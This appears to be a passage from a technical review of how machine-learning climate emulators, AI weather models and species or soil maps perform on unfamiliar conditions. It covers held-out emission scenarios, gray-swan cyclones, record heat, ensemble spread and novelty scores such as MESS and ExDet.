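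Normally the networks train on history and three scenarios of future emissions (low, high and very high), and are tested on a medium scenario. The team instead held out each of the other scenarios in turn. On the low scenario, U-Net's temperature error was 45% to 67% larger than in the normal test, depending on which climate model it emulated, and ClimaX's was 30% to 135% larger. On the very high scenario, U-Net's error was 28% to 69% larger. On the high scenario, which lies between others in the training data, its error was 11% to 25% smaller than normal. This pattern is consistent with networks that interpolate well and extrapolate badly, as in the experiment by Rasp and colleagues.

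The percentages don't measure the effect of the shift alone, because one scenario may be harder to predict than another even for a network trained on it. ConvLSTM's results changed by about 4% or less in every scenario, which could mean that it is robust or that it responds only weakly to its inputs.

In a follow-up, *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained the networks only on the years 1850 to 2014, so the training data included no future scenario. Compared with errors on months held back from the same period, precipitation errors under very high emissions were 3.5% to 8.4% higher. Temperature errors were 6% to 8% higher for ClimaX, but about 3% to 5% lower for the two simpler designs. ClimaX had the smallest errors overall, but its accuracy fell the most.

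These changes offer little reassurance, though they seem small, because the networks were already inaccurate on the historical test. Their errors there were between 0.8 and 1.1, whereas good emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3, as the team acknowledges. If the outcomes are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so the networks had little skill to lose in a new climate. The team did not examine in either study whether the networks' output could be used to detect the larger errors.

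### Rewriting the inputs

Some learned models keep working in a warmer climate. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) mention a network for small-scale ocean currents and another that classifies thunderstorms. Both rely heavily on velocities, whose distribution changes little with warming. The team transforms other inputs so that their distributions change less.

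Humidity is the simplest case. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Near sea level, air can hold about 26 grams at 30 °C and about 33 grams at 34 °C. If the training climate never exceeds 30 °C, air at 34 °C that is 80% saturated contains about 27 grams, more than is possible in any training example, although its relative humidity of 80% is ordinary.

The team replaced three inputs of a network that predicts the effects of small-scale processes such as convection:

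- **Specific humidity** became relative humidity.
- **Temperature** became buoyancy, which expresses how much lighter a parcel of air rising from near the surface would be than the air around it. If the surface and the air above both warm, this difference changes much less than the temperature.
- **Latent heat flux**, the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface, became a quantity that depends mainly on wind. The team obtained it by dividing out how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

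They trained networks on a water-covered planet 4 °C colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 °C warmer, a gap of 8 °C. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared watts per square metre, with linear regression for comparison:

| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 |
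| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Network trained on the warm climate, original inputs | 386 | 362 |

With the original inputs, the network was more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate and far less accurate in the warm one. Rewriting the inputs removed about 80% of its error in the warm climate, and relative humidity accounted for most of the gain. The network was then only 17% worse than one trained on the warm climate. On a planet with continents, the rewritten inputs reduced the error from 709 to 292.

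Beucler and colleagues found that the longer the original network trained on the cold climate, the larger its error in the warm climate became. An analyst with only cold-climate data would have seen the network improve. General methods against overfitting did not reliably help. Dropout combined with batch normalisation increased the warm-climate error from 2,167 to 3,225, although it helped greatly when the team moved the network from the water planet to one with continents.

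The method assumes that the relation between the rewritten inputs and the outcome stays the same. Choosing the inputs takes expert knowledge, and the team ranked its candidates by testing them on a warmer simulation, so it used some information from outside the training climate. The rewriting for evaporation works less well over land, where plants and dry soil limit evaporation. Carbon dioxide was not an input, so the tests provide little information about its direct effects.

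Rewritten inputs also change what a novelty score can detect. A score based on specific humidity would flag the air with 27 grams of vapour, while one based on relative humidity would not. Using relative humidity avoids a false alarm if the relation still holds, but removes the warning if it doesn't.

All these results come from single predictions, not from a running climate model. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) tested the use of relative humidity together with other design changes in a running model. The combined changes improved the simulation of an unseen warmer climate, but not enough to replace training on several climates.

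### Learning from unlabelled warm data

Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, let a network find the stable quantities by itself. It needs inputs from both climates, but outcomes only from the cooler one. The inputs are the temperature and water content at 30 heights. A first network, the encoder, turns the two values at each height into three new numbers, and a second one, the decoder, tries to recover the original values from them. Two of the three numbers must have nearly the same distribution in both climates, while the third can hold information that differs between them. A third network predicts the effects of clouds and convection from the two stable numbers only. All three train together on the loss

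total loss = a × reconstruction error + b × prediction error + c × distance between climates

The distance is the earth mover's distance, which for single numbers is found by sorting both samples and averaging the differences between paired values. For {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 6}, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.33. If c is too large, the encoder can make the distance small by returning almost the same number for every input, which makes its output useless for prediction. The researchers therefore chose the largest c they tried that avoided this.

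In a climate 4 °C warmer than the training climate, the average R² over five predicted quantities was:

| Inputs | Training climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA therefore recovered more than half of the skill that the original network lost. Its advantage over the network with relative humidity and buoyancy is less certain. When Liu and O'Gorman added heating by radiation to the task, the two methods did about equally well in the warm climate, and CERA's results varied more between random starting points. For rainfall above 300 mm per day, CERA came close to the reference, whereas the original network produced too many such events and the network with relative humidity and buoyancy produced too few. CERA was weakest in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere. Liu and O'Gorman have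 not yet tested it inside a running climate model.

The warm inputs could come from an ordinary climate simulation or from past observations with projected warming added. The greater risk is that two inputs may look equivalent after alignment but lead to different outcomes. If the grid operator aligned old and new summers this way, the encoder could match their hottest days and give a 41 °C day the same number it used to give a 35 °C day. The model would then forecast 1,350 MW, although the true demand is 1,530 MW in one city and 1,440 MW in the other. Convection is a better candidate for alignment because it depends strongly on temperature differences between heights and less on the temperature itself.

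### Training on simulated warm climates

The most direct remedy is to include warm climates in the training data. In the early experiments, this was enough for both the random forest and the neural network to work at the higher temperature. Rewriting the inputs can improve accuracy further. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both the cold and the warm climate, those with rewritten inputs were more accurate in about 95% of comparisons.

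However, as with transfer learning, the emulator can reproduce the errors of the simulation that supplies the data. For example, if the simulation dries the soil too slowly, the emulator will too. A novelty score would not detect this, because a day from a 4 °C warmer world would now be close to the training data even if the simulation was wrong about it.

The choice of training simulations also matters. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes three versions of ACE2 with different training data. One learned only from simulations of the historical period. ACE2-SOM learned from climates that had settled at one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. ACE2S-SHiELD+ learned from a mixture that includes simulations with steadily rising ocean temperatures and randomly varying carbon dioxide. The random variation is useful because it breaks the link between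 carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, so a rule based only on carbon dioxide no longer fits the data.

In *ACE2-SOM* (2024), the emulator matched or outperformed a baseline model in reproducing the patterns of change between settled climates. It was less reliable for climates still adjusting to a change in carbon dioxide, which its training data did not include. The real climate will keep adjusting for as long as carbon dioxide rises, and for some time afterwards.

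## Weather forecasts of events without precedent

Warming the whole ocean changes the atmosphere everywhere at once. But in a weather forecast, conditions may be ordinary everywhere except for one event, such as a hurricane or a heatwave, that is stronger than any in the training data. Researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. Few such events are available for testing a model, but researchers can create more test cases by deleting real events from the training data.

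### Deleting the strongest cyclones

For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They first removed every sample with an air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which was a quarter of the data. Tropical cyclones are stronger the lower the pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step scale of hurricane strength. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa.

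The smaller amount of data could also have caused poor forecasts. To check this, the team trained a second version on an equally small set, made by removing weaker samples at random, and a third on all the data. They trained five networks of each version from different random starting weights.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The team made 255 forecasts of it with each version of the model, running its five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. Almost every forecast from the versions trained on all the data or the randomly reduced set reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms showed the hurricane weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Sun and colleagues write that this version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, "giving no signal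 that its forecast is inaccurate".

Results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast began after the storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, this version weakened it, much as AI models drift back toward the climate they learned when started in a warmer one. No forecast reached the actual minimum pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

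Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the version trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as accurately as the other versions did.

A novelty score might have caught some of these cases. No training sample had a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, so a check on the lowest tropical pressure would have flagged every forecast that began from a strong storm. A check on the lowest pressure anywhere on Earth would have missed them, because storms in the middle latitudes often have pressures that low. Forecasts that began while the storm was still weak are harder to flag, since their starting states were familiar. Scoring the later steps of these forecasts would hardly help, because the model failed to deepen the storm and the states it produced remained close to its training data.

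Checking whether the forecast obeys physical laws is another possibility. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces in a tropical cyclone nearly balance:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model had trained on all the data and forecast the storm fairly well. A violation would therefore be weak evidence that the input was unfamiliar.

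The team also trained models with strong storms removed from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean than the model trained without any strong storms. They predicted that every tested storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong storms from that ocean performed about as well as the one trained on all the data.

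FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another. Training on strong mid-latitude storms did not help in the same way. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A model may thus be able to handle an event without local precedent if its training data include an event elsewhere with similar physics, not just a similar value of one variable. Sun and colleagues studied only one model, and they describe extending the result to other AI weather models as speculation.

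Physics-based models can simulate extreme events that are missing from an AI model's training data, though this helps only with events that someone thought to simulate. According to GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026), a press release about later work by some of the same researchers, as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans.

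### The Dubai rain of April 2024

A real gray swan occurred on 16 April 2024, when heavy rain flooded Dubai. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km area around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data of the AI models GraphCast and FuXi was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined what the two models forecast.

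GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast the time and place of the storm well, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. Both models were trained on much the same ERA5 data, so a score measuring the input's distance from those data would have been about the same for both. A flag based on that score would have been a useful warning for FuXi but a false alarm for GraphCast.

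Whether a score would have risen depends on how an analyst calculated it. A check on each variable separately would have missed how unusual the conditions over Dubai were, because the humidity and the wind from the south were each within their past range, though near its edge. Their combination, which determines how much moisture flows north, was far outside its past range.

The comparison region matters just as much. Sun and colleagues found many storms with similar physics and at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere between 20° and 50° latitude. The input was unfamiliar relative to Dubai's own past but not relative to that whole band.

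The team uses "translocation" to mean learning from stronger events in other places, and "extrapolation" to mean learning from weaker events in the same place. They suggest that GraphCast forecast the Dubai storm by translocation. As evidence, they calculated which inputs affect its rain forecast for Dubai six hours later, and found some influence from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is only indirect, because a distant input can influence a forecast even if the model learned nothing from distant storms. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, as was done with FourCastNet, would give stronger evidence, but the team decided it would take too much computation.

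The researchers found no evidence that GraphCast extrapolated. It also forecast the most extreme cases in the hemisphere poorly. Its five-day forecasts were too low for the five heaviest rainfall events of this type between 2020 and 2023, each of which brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours. They attribute this to the rarity of such events and to neural networks' difficulty in learning fine detail. GraphCast therefore probably succeeded over Dubai with an event that was new to Dubai but not to the model.

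### Record heat in single forecasts

Individual storms are weak evidence of how often AI models fail. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined records worldwide. They defined a heat record as a temperature in a grid cell above the highest value for that cell and time of year in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, the period many AI models are trained on. They found 162,751 such records in 2020. They compared mainly deterministic AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model.

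HRES did better than the AI models, which forecast too few heat records and predicted temperatures that were too low on record-breaking days. Their error grew with the margin by which the temperature broke the old record. This pattern is what one would expect from models that cannot extrapolate.

A forecast that averages over possible outcomes would also be expected to understate extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Deterministic AI models trained on squared error predict the average outcome for a given starting state, whereas HRES calculates one physically possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme.

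An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the grid operator's city has a record of 39 °C, and a physics-based forecast for five days ahead is always either 41 or 35 °C. Over 1,000 days, the outcomes are:

| Physics-based forecast | Days | Reach 41 °C | Stay at 35 °C | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 38 °C |
| 35 °C | 900 | 50 | 850 | 35.3 °C |

An AI model that had the same information and learned perfectly from squared error would forecast 38 °C on the first group of days and 35.3 °C on the second. On the 100 days that break the record, the physics-based forecast has an RMSE of 4.2 °C and the AI forecast has one of 4.5 °C. Over all 1,000 days, the AI forecast has the lower RMSE, at 1.6 °C compared with 1.9 °C for the physics-based forecast. The AI looks worse on record days because the comparison selects days by their outcome, which favours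 whichever forecast predicts more extreme values.

Besides measuring errors on record days, Zhang and colleagues counted how many records each model forecasts. This count doesn't select days by outcome, and the AI models fell short on it too. But averaging also lowers the count. In the example, the physics-based model forecasts exactly as many records as occur, although half are on the wrong days, while the AI model never forecasts one.

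Wessel and colleagues have shown that the earlier study's results don't prove a failure to extrapolate, but not that averaging explains the whole shortfall. Short-range forecasts should help distinguish the two explanations, because averaging has little effect on them. A forecast that is several degrees too cool is harder to attribute to averaging if it is for tomorrow than if it is for next week.

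The cause also matters less to someone who receives only one forecast. If an operator prepares for 38 °C and the city reaches 41 °C, the reserve power will fall short whatever caused the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore identified a real risk in using deterministic AI forecasts to warn of record heat.

### Record heat in ensembles

An ensemble avoids the problem of averaging because its members can include the extreme. Wessel and colleagues compared three ensembles for the year 2022, with forecasts of the temperature over land from 12 hours to five days ahead:

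- ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with 50 members
- WeatherNext Gen, Google's operational version of its model GenCast, with 56 members
- WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model, with 64 members

They also included the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction. They used ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference, which HRES also starts from. Their definition of a record was similar to the earlier one, but they compared each temperature only with past values for the same hour of the day, so that warm nights could count too.

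One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of a record and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Giving a record a 30% chance costs 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The main results were:

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast | Brier score compared with raw physics |
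|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% better |
| WeatherNext Gen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% better |

The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The raw physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of records, which occurred 1.48 times as often as its forecasts implied. For the two AI ensembles, this ratio was close to 1. The AI ensembles also scored better than the raw physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time.

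Even a perfect ensemble would have some misses in the first column. Suppose every day has a 1% chance of a record, and each member of a 50-member ensemble exceeds the record with the same probability. The chance that no member does so on a given day is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A record set on such a day is above every member, even though the members' probabilities were correct. Larger ensembles also miss fewer records. If a 50-member ensemble misses 40% of records, a 64-member ensemble with the same probabilities would still miss at least about 31%. The larger size of WeatherNext 2 therefore explains only part of its lower figure.

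The statistical correction explains much more. For each grid cell, it adjusts the ensemble's average and variance using past forecasts:

- corrected average = a + b × (ensemble average) + a seasonal term
- corrected variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

Wessel and colleagues estimated the correction's constants from forecasts made in 2018 and 2019. For example, the correction might raise the raw ensemble's average from 37 °C to 38 °C and its variance from 1 to 2.5. With normal distributions, the chance of exceeding 39 °C would then rise from about 2% to 26%. The correction reduced the share of missed records to the level of the AI ensembles. Most of the raw ensemble's misses were therefore due to local bias and too narrow a spread, not to an inability of the physics to produce record heat.

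The correction also forecast too many records, with only 0.72 occurring for each one it forecast. The AI ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores. They had probably learned much of the local correction, and something more, from their training data.

### Which records, and which training years

The size of the AI models' lead depends on which data set supplies the reference temperatures. For 2022, the operational analysis contained 795,818 records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The data sets differ most over mountains, partly because ERA5 has a much coarser grid. Both Google models finished their training on the operational analysis, so they may have learned its local peculiarities.

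When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles still missed fewer records than the physics-based one. Their Brier scores for records were better than its scores in forecasts for midday Greenwich time but worse in forecasts for midnight. The AI ensembles' spread had been about right against the operational analysis but was much too narrow against ERA5. The team traced most of the poorer scores to records that the AI models had given a high probability and that occurred in the operational analysis but not in ERA5.

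Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, 50 to 52% of heat records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models were still better, but by much less than in the main test. All the ensembles are bound to miss more records at stations, because a thermometer measures one point while a grid cell is about 25 km wide. Without a correction for that location, an operator who uses a local thermometer would find about half of its heat records above the AI ensemble's entire range.

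Another problem is that the test's records exceed the values of 1979–2017, but the models had also trained on later data. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) states that WeatherNext Gen's forecasts for each year come from a model whose final training ended at the start of that year. The model used for 2022 had therefore trained on data from 2018 to 2021, which already matched some of the 2022 "records".

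The 1/n rule for records gives a rough estimate of how many records in the test were new to WeatherNext Gen. In an unchanging climate with independent years, a new year exceeds the previous 39 with probability 1/40 and the previous 43 with probability 1/44. A value that exceeds the first 39 years therefore has a 40/44, or 91%, chance of exceeding the other four as well. Warming lowers this chance because the recent years were hotter, but most of the records were probably still new to the model for that place and time of year.

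The evidence from WeatherNext 2 is less certain because the model's training data may include the 2022 heatwaves used in the test. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to make choices during development, then trained the finished research model on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google says the forecasts in its public archive, which starts in 2022, come from an operational version of that model. It lists the training data as ERA5 and the operational analysis but gives no final year, so the operational version may also have been trained on 2022. WeatherNext Gen's results are nearly as good and don't have this problem, so they are safer evidence.

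Wessel and colleagues also tested an earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, on the year 2020. It clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble on record-breaking events when they used ERA5 as the reference, but it did worst of all the models against the operational analysis. It also had a small advantage from starting with ERA5 data, which combines observations from 12-hour windows. A starting state for midnight therefore includes observations made up to nine hours later, which a real forecaster would not have.

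The test covers a single year and a single variable. Many of its hundreds of thousands of records belong to the same few heatwaves, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to forecast than rain or wind. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and state that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. However, any such limits did not make these AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022.

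### Whether spread works as a warning

In the heat forecasts, a larger spread did indicate larger ordinary errors. When Wessel and colleagues grouped the AI forecasts by spread, each group's errors were close in size to its spread. The only exception was WeatherNext Gen, whose widest ensembles had a spread slightly smaller than their errors. The raw physics-based ensemble's spread was only 65 to 70% of its typical error at short range, rising to about 88% after five days.

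The European heatwave of July 2022 shows how a narrow ensemble spread can mislead. Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July. The physics-based ensemble then converged on a temperature that was too low. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, the actual temperature was above every member's forecast, yet a user would have taken the shrinking spread as a sign of growing certainty. WeatherNext Gen kept substantial probability near the actual temperature. In Brussels, though, the AI models at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

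For tropical cyclones, the AI ensembles have a narrower spread than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 178 storms. The AI models included GenCast and FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2. Of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, FGN gave the actual location a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90%, and the operational GenCast did so for 78%. But both AI models forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference.

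The team used rank histograms to test the spread. An ensemble of 49 members divides the possible outcomes into 50 ranks, from below all members to above all members. If the ensemble is calibrated, the outcome falls into each rank about 2% of the time. If the spread is too narrow, the outcome falls too often into the lowest and highest ranks.

Both AI ensembles showed this pattern for the strongest winds during a storm, with more cases in the highest rank than in the lowest, so winds were too often stronger than in any member. The physics-based ensemble had the opposite fault, a spread that was too wide. The AI ensembles' spread was therefore about right for heat over land, at least against the operational analysis, but too narrow for cyclone winds. The tests cover different years and versions, but they give no reason to assume that a spread reliable for one kind of extreme will be reliable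 for another.

The weak winds may partly come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the storms that FGN and GenCast produced were closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational analysis, even though both models were later trained on that analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues consider the lingering influence of ERA5 a possible but unproven cause. If they are right, all the ensemble members share the same error, so the spread between them cannot reveal it.

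A user might learn more by asking why the members differ. Alet and colleagues built FGN from four separately trained networks. Each network produces 14 of the 56 members in their tests by using different random numbers. The variance of the ensemble therefore has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the networks + variance between the networks' averages

Suppose the average variance within the networks is 4 on one day, and the networks' average forecasts are 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C. The variance between them is 2.5, so the total is 6.5. On another day, all four networks forecast an average of 40 °C, and the variance within them is 6.5. The ensemble spread is about 2.5 °C on both days, but the networks' averages differ only on the first. Researchers use this kind of disagreement as a novelty score.

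The team designed the four networks to represent uncertainty about the model itself, but pooling the members into one ensemble hides this information. An analyst could recover it by tracking which network produced each member. But four networks give only a rough estimate, and they may disagree because one is faulty. During development, Alet and colleagues found that one network sometimes produced unstable forecasts, and they replaced it.

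The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet is a more direct test of whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar conditions, although Sun and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. All 255 forecasts from the five networks trained without strong storms wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would stay below Category 5. The networks had the same design and the same gap in their training data. An ensemble can therefore give a narrow, wrong forecast when a user most needs a warning. Newer models trained to produce a realistic spread might do better, but a similar test would be needed to show this.

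The good results for record heat do not replace such a test, because a model can give calibrated probabilities for records without detecting unfamiliar inputs. Record heat can follow from a familiar starting state, and a model can learn how often ordinary summer weather leads to extreme heat without computing how similar today's weather is to its training data.

Good calibration over all records could also hide a failure on the few forecasts that start from unfamiliar states. Researchers could check for this by scoring how novel each starting state is, then measuring calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Wessel and colleagues grouped their results by region, lead time and how extreme the temperature was, but not by how familiar the starting state was. They suggest two other tests. One is to remove extreme events from the training data of newer models, as with FourCastNet,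 and the other is to use large sets of simulations, which contain heatwaves that are possible in today's climate but have not yet happened. In both, researchers would know in advance which events were missing from the training data and could check whether the spread widens when one approaches.

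## Environmental models with a built-in novelty check

Since 2010, ecologists who map where a species could live have had software that scores how unfamiliar the conditions are at every point on the map. Their task is simpler because such a map may use only eight climate averages per site, while a weather model starts from the state of the whole atmosphere.

### Range checks on species maps

A species distribution model learns how the presence of a species depends on climate, using places where observers have found it and often places where they haven't. It then predicts where else the species could live. Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, fitted such models to the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since people introduced it in 1935. They had 1,183 records of toads and 451 of absence, along with variables such as annual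 rainfall and the maximum temperature of the warmest month.

Most of the models gave similar maps for today's climate, but the maps differed widely in a scenario with average temperatures 2.8 to 5.4 °C higher. Accuracy on held-back records did not help to choose between the models. It had a correlation of only −0.2 with how well a model's future map matched one from a separate model of the toad's physiology.

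The team therefore added a check to MaxEnt, a free program for such maps. This check, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), compares a site with a set of reference sites, usually the training data, one variable at a time. Let p be the site's value for a variable, min and max the lowest and highest reference values, and f the percentage of reference sites with a lower value than p. The similarity for that variable, as given in *Projected distribution patterns of Alpinia officinarum in China under future climate scenarios*, is:

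- 100 × (p − min)/(max − min) if f = 0
- 2f if f is above 0 and at most 50
- 2 × (100 − f) if f is between 50 and 100
- 100 × (max − p)/(max − min) if f = 100

The site's MESS value is the lowest similarity among its variables. It is 100 if the site is at the median for every variable, and negative if at least one variable is outside the reference range.

Suppose the reference sites have maximum temperatures from 20 to 40 °C and annual rainfall from 200 to 2,200 mm. A new site has a temperature of 43 °C, which is above all of them, and 1,050 mm of rain, which is more than 30% of them receive:

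- temperature: 100 × (40 − 43)/20 = −15
- rainfall: 2 × 30 = 60

The MESS value is −15, so the site is novel, and the software reports temperature as the variable responsible. *r.mess* (van Breugel, 2013) documents another version of the tool that can also report the average similarity. The average here would be 22.5, which would hide that the temperature is outside the range.

The check helped explain a disagreement about the toad's future in southern Australia. An earlier published map had shown suitable areas there, and Elith and colleagues got similar results when they used the same absence records. The MESS values showed that models trained on these records had to extrapolate even in today's climate. This made the southern predictions doubtful but didn't prove them wrong.

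### Unfamiliar combinations of familiar values

MESS can miss a site that is unusual only in its combination of values. Suppose a second site has a temperature of 33 °C, higher than at 85% of the reference sites, and 1,600 mm of rain, more than at 90% of them. The similarities are 30 and 20, so its MESS value is 20 and the site seems familiar. But if the hot reference sites are all dry, none of them resembles this hot, wet one. Elith and colleagues pointed out this limitation and recommended testing separately for changes in the correlations between variables.

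Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, combined both checks in a tool called ExDet. According to the manual for GRASS GIS's *r.exdet*, its first score adds up how far each variable falls outside the reference range, while MESS uses only the worst variable. If temperature and rainfall had similarities of −15 and −10, MESS would be −15, but the sum would be −25 on the same scale.

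The second score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between variables. ExDet divides a site's distance by the largest distance among the reference sites, so a score above 1 indicates a novel combination. If temperature and rainfall follow bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of −0.9, the hot, wet site has a distance of about 5.2. If the largest reference distance is 3.7, the site scores above 1 and ExDet flags it.

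Mesgaran and colleagues tried the tool on an Australian shrub that people have planted in many other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points had all their values within the reference range, but 6,617 of these (61%) had unusual combinations of values. A range check would not have flagged those 6,617 points, though the model's predictions there may still have been right.

### The area where a map's error estimate holds

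Other maps show continuous quantities, such as soil properties or the number of plant species, which researchers measure at a few hundred places and predict everywhere else. One global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although it had no samples from either region. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed a method for deciding which parts of such a map to trust. It works as follows:

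1. Convert each input variable to standard deviations from its training average.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point, measured in these weighted variables and not in kilometres.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, using only the neighbours that cross-validation would have left in the training set.
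6. Discard outliers among these values and use the largest remaining one as the threshold.

The cross-validation in step 5 divides the training data into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. A value is an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The area of applicability consists of all locations with an index at or below the threshold. These locations are no farther from the training data than the points used to estimate the model's error, so the error estimate should apply to them on average.

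For example, suppose temperature has an importance of 2 and rainfall an importance of 1. A new location differs from its nearest training point by 0.5 standard deviations in temperature and 1 in rainfall, so the distance is √((2 × 0.5)² + 1²), or about 1.4. If the average distance between training points is 2.8, the index is 1.4 / 2.8, or 0.5. If the training points' own index values have a 25th percentile of 0.08 and a 75th percentile of 0.20, values above 0.38 are outliers. The largest remaining value might be 0.36. The new location's index is higher than that, so it would be outside the area of applicability.

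### Whether error rises with the index

The true value of a real quantity is rarely known at every point on a map, so the main evidence comes from artificial data. In the preprint of the same paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) created 972 prediction tasks by calculating an artificial quantity from real European climate data. In each task, they trained a random forest on 25 to 100 places and compared its map with the truth. They used a slightly different threshold, the 95th percentile of the index among the training points. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error to within 0.002, for a quantity between 0 and 1. Errors outside the area were considerably larger.

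They examined one task with 50 training places in detail:

| Part of the map | RMSE | Correlation of prediction with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Outside it | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Whole map | 0.10 | 0.92 |

These RMSE values imply that only about 4% of the map was outside, so the error for the whole map barely reflected how poor the predictions were there. The index correlated with the size of the error at each point at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's 500 trees, a common measure of uncertainty for such maps, did not match the pattern of errors. This is expected with decision trees, because both their predictions and their disagreement level off beyond the data.

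The threshold also depends on how the analyst chooses the folds. In another test, the training data consisted of 50 clusters of ten neighbouring points. Random folds put near-identical neighbours on both sides of the split and gave an error of 0.021, while leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was close to the true error inside its resulting area (0.024 and 0.043 respectively), but the area from random folds was much smaller. An analyst who reports the random-fold error for the whole map therefore overstates where it applies.

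The method may work less well in practice than it does on artificial data. Meyer and Pebesma note that their artificial quantity was a clear function of the climate variables, so most large errors came from gaps in the data. In a real soil map, much of the error may come from causes that none of the inputs describe, and the index would then predict the error less well. They also note that taking the logarithm of an input variable would hardly change a random forest's predictions but could greatly change the area of applicability.

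The importance weights can cause the index to miss unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a river model receives carbon dioxide concentration as an input, but the concentration hardly varied in the training data. The model will give it almost no importance, so if the concentration doubles, the index and the model's prediction will barely change, even though the river might.

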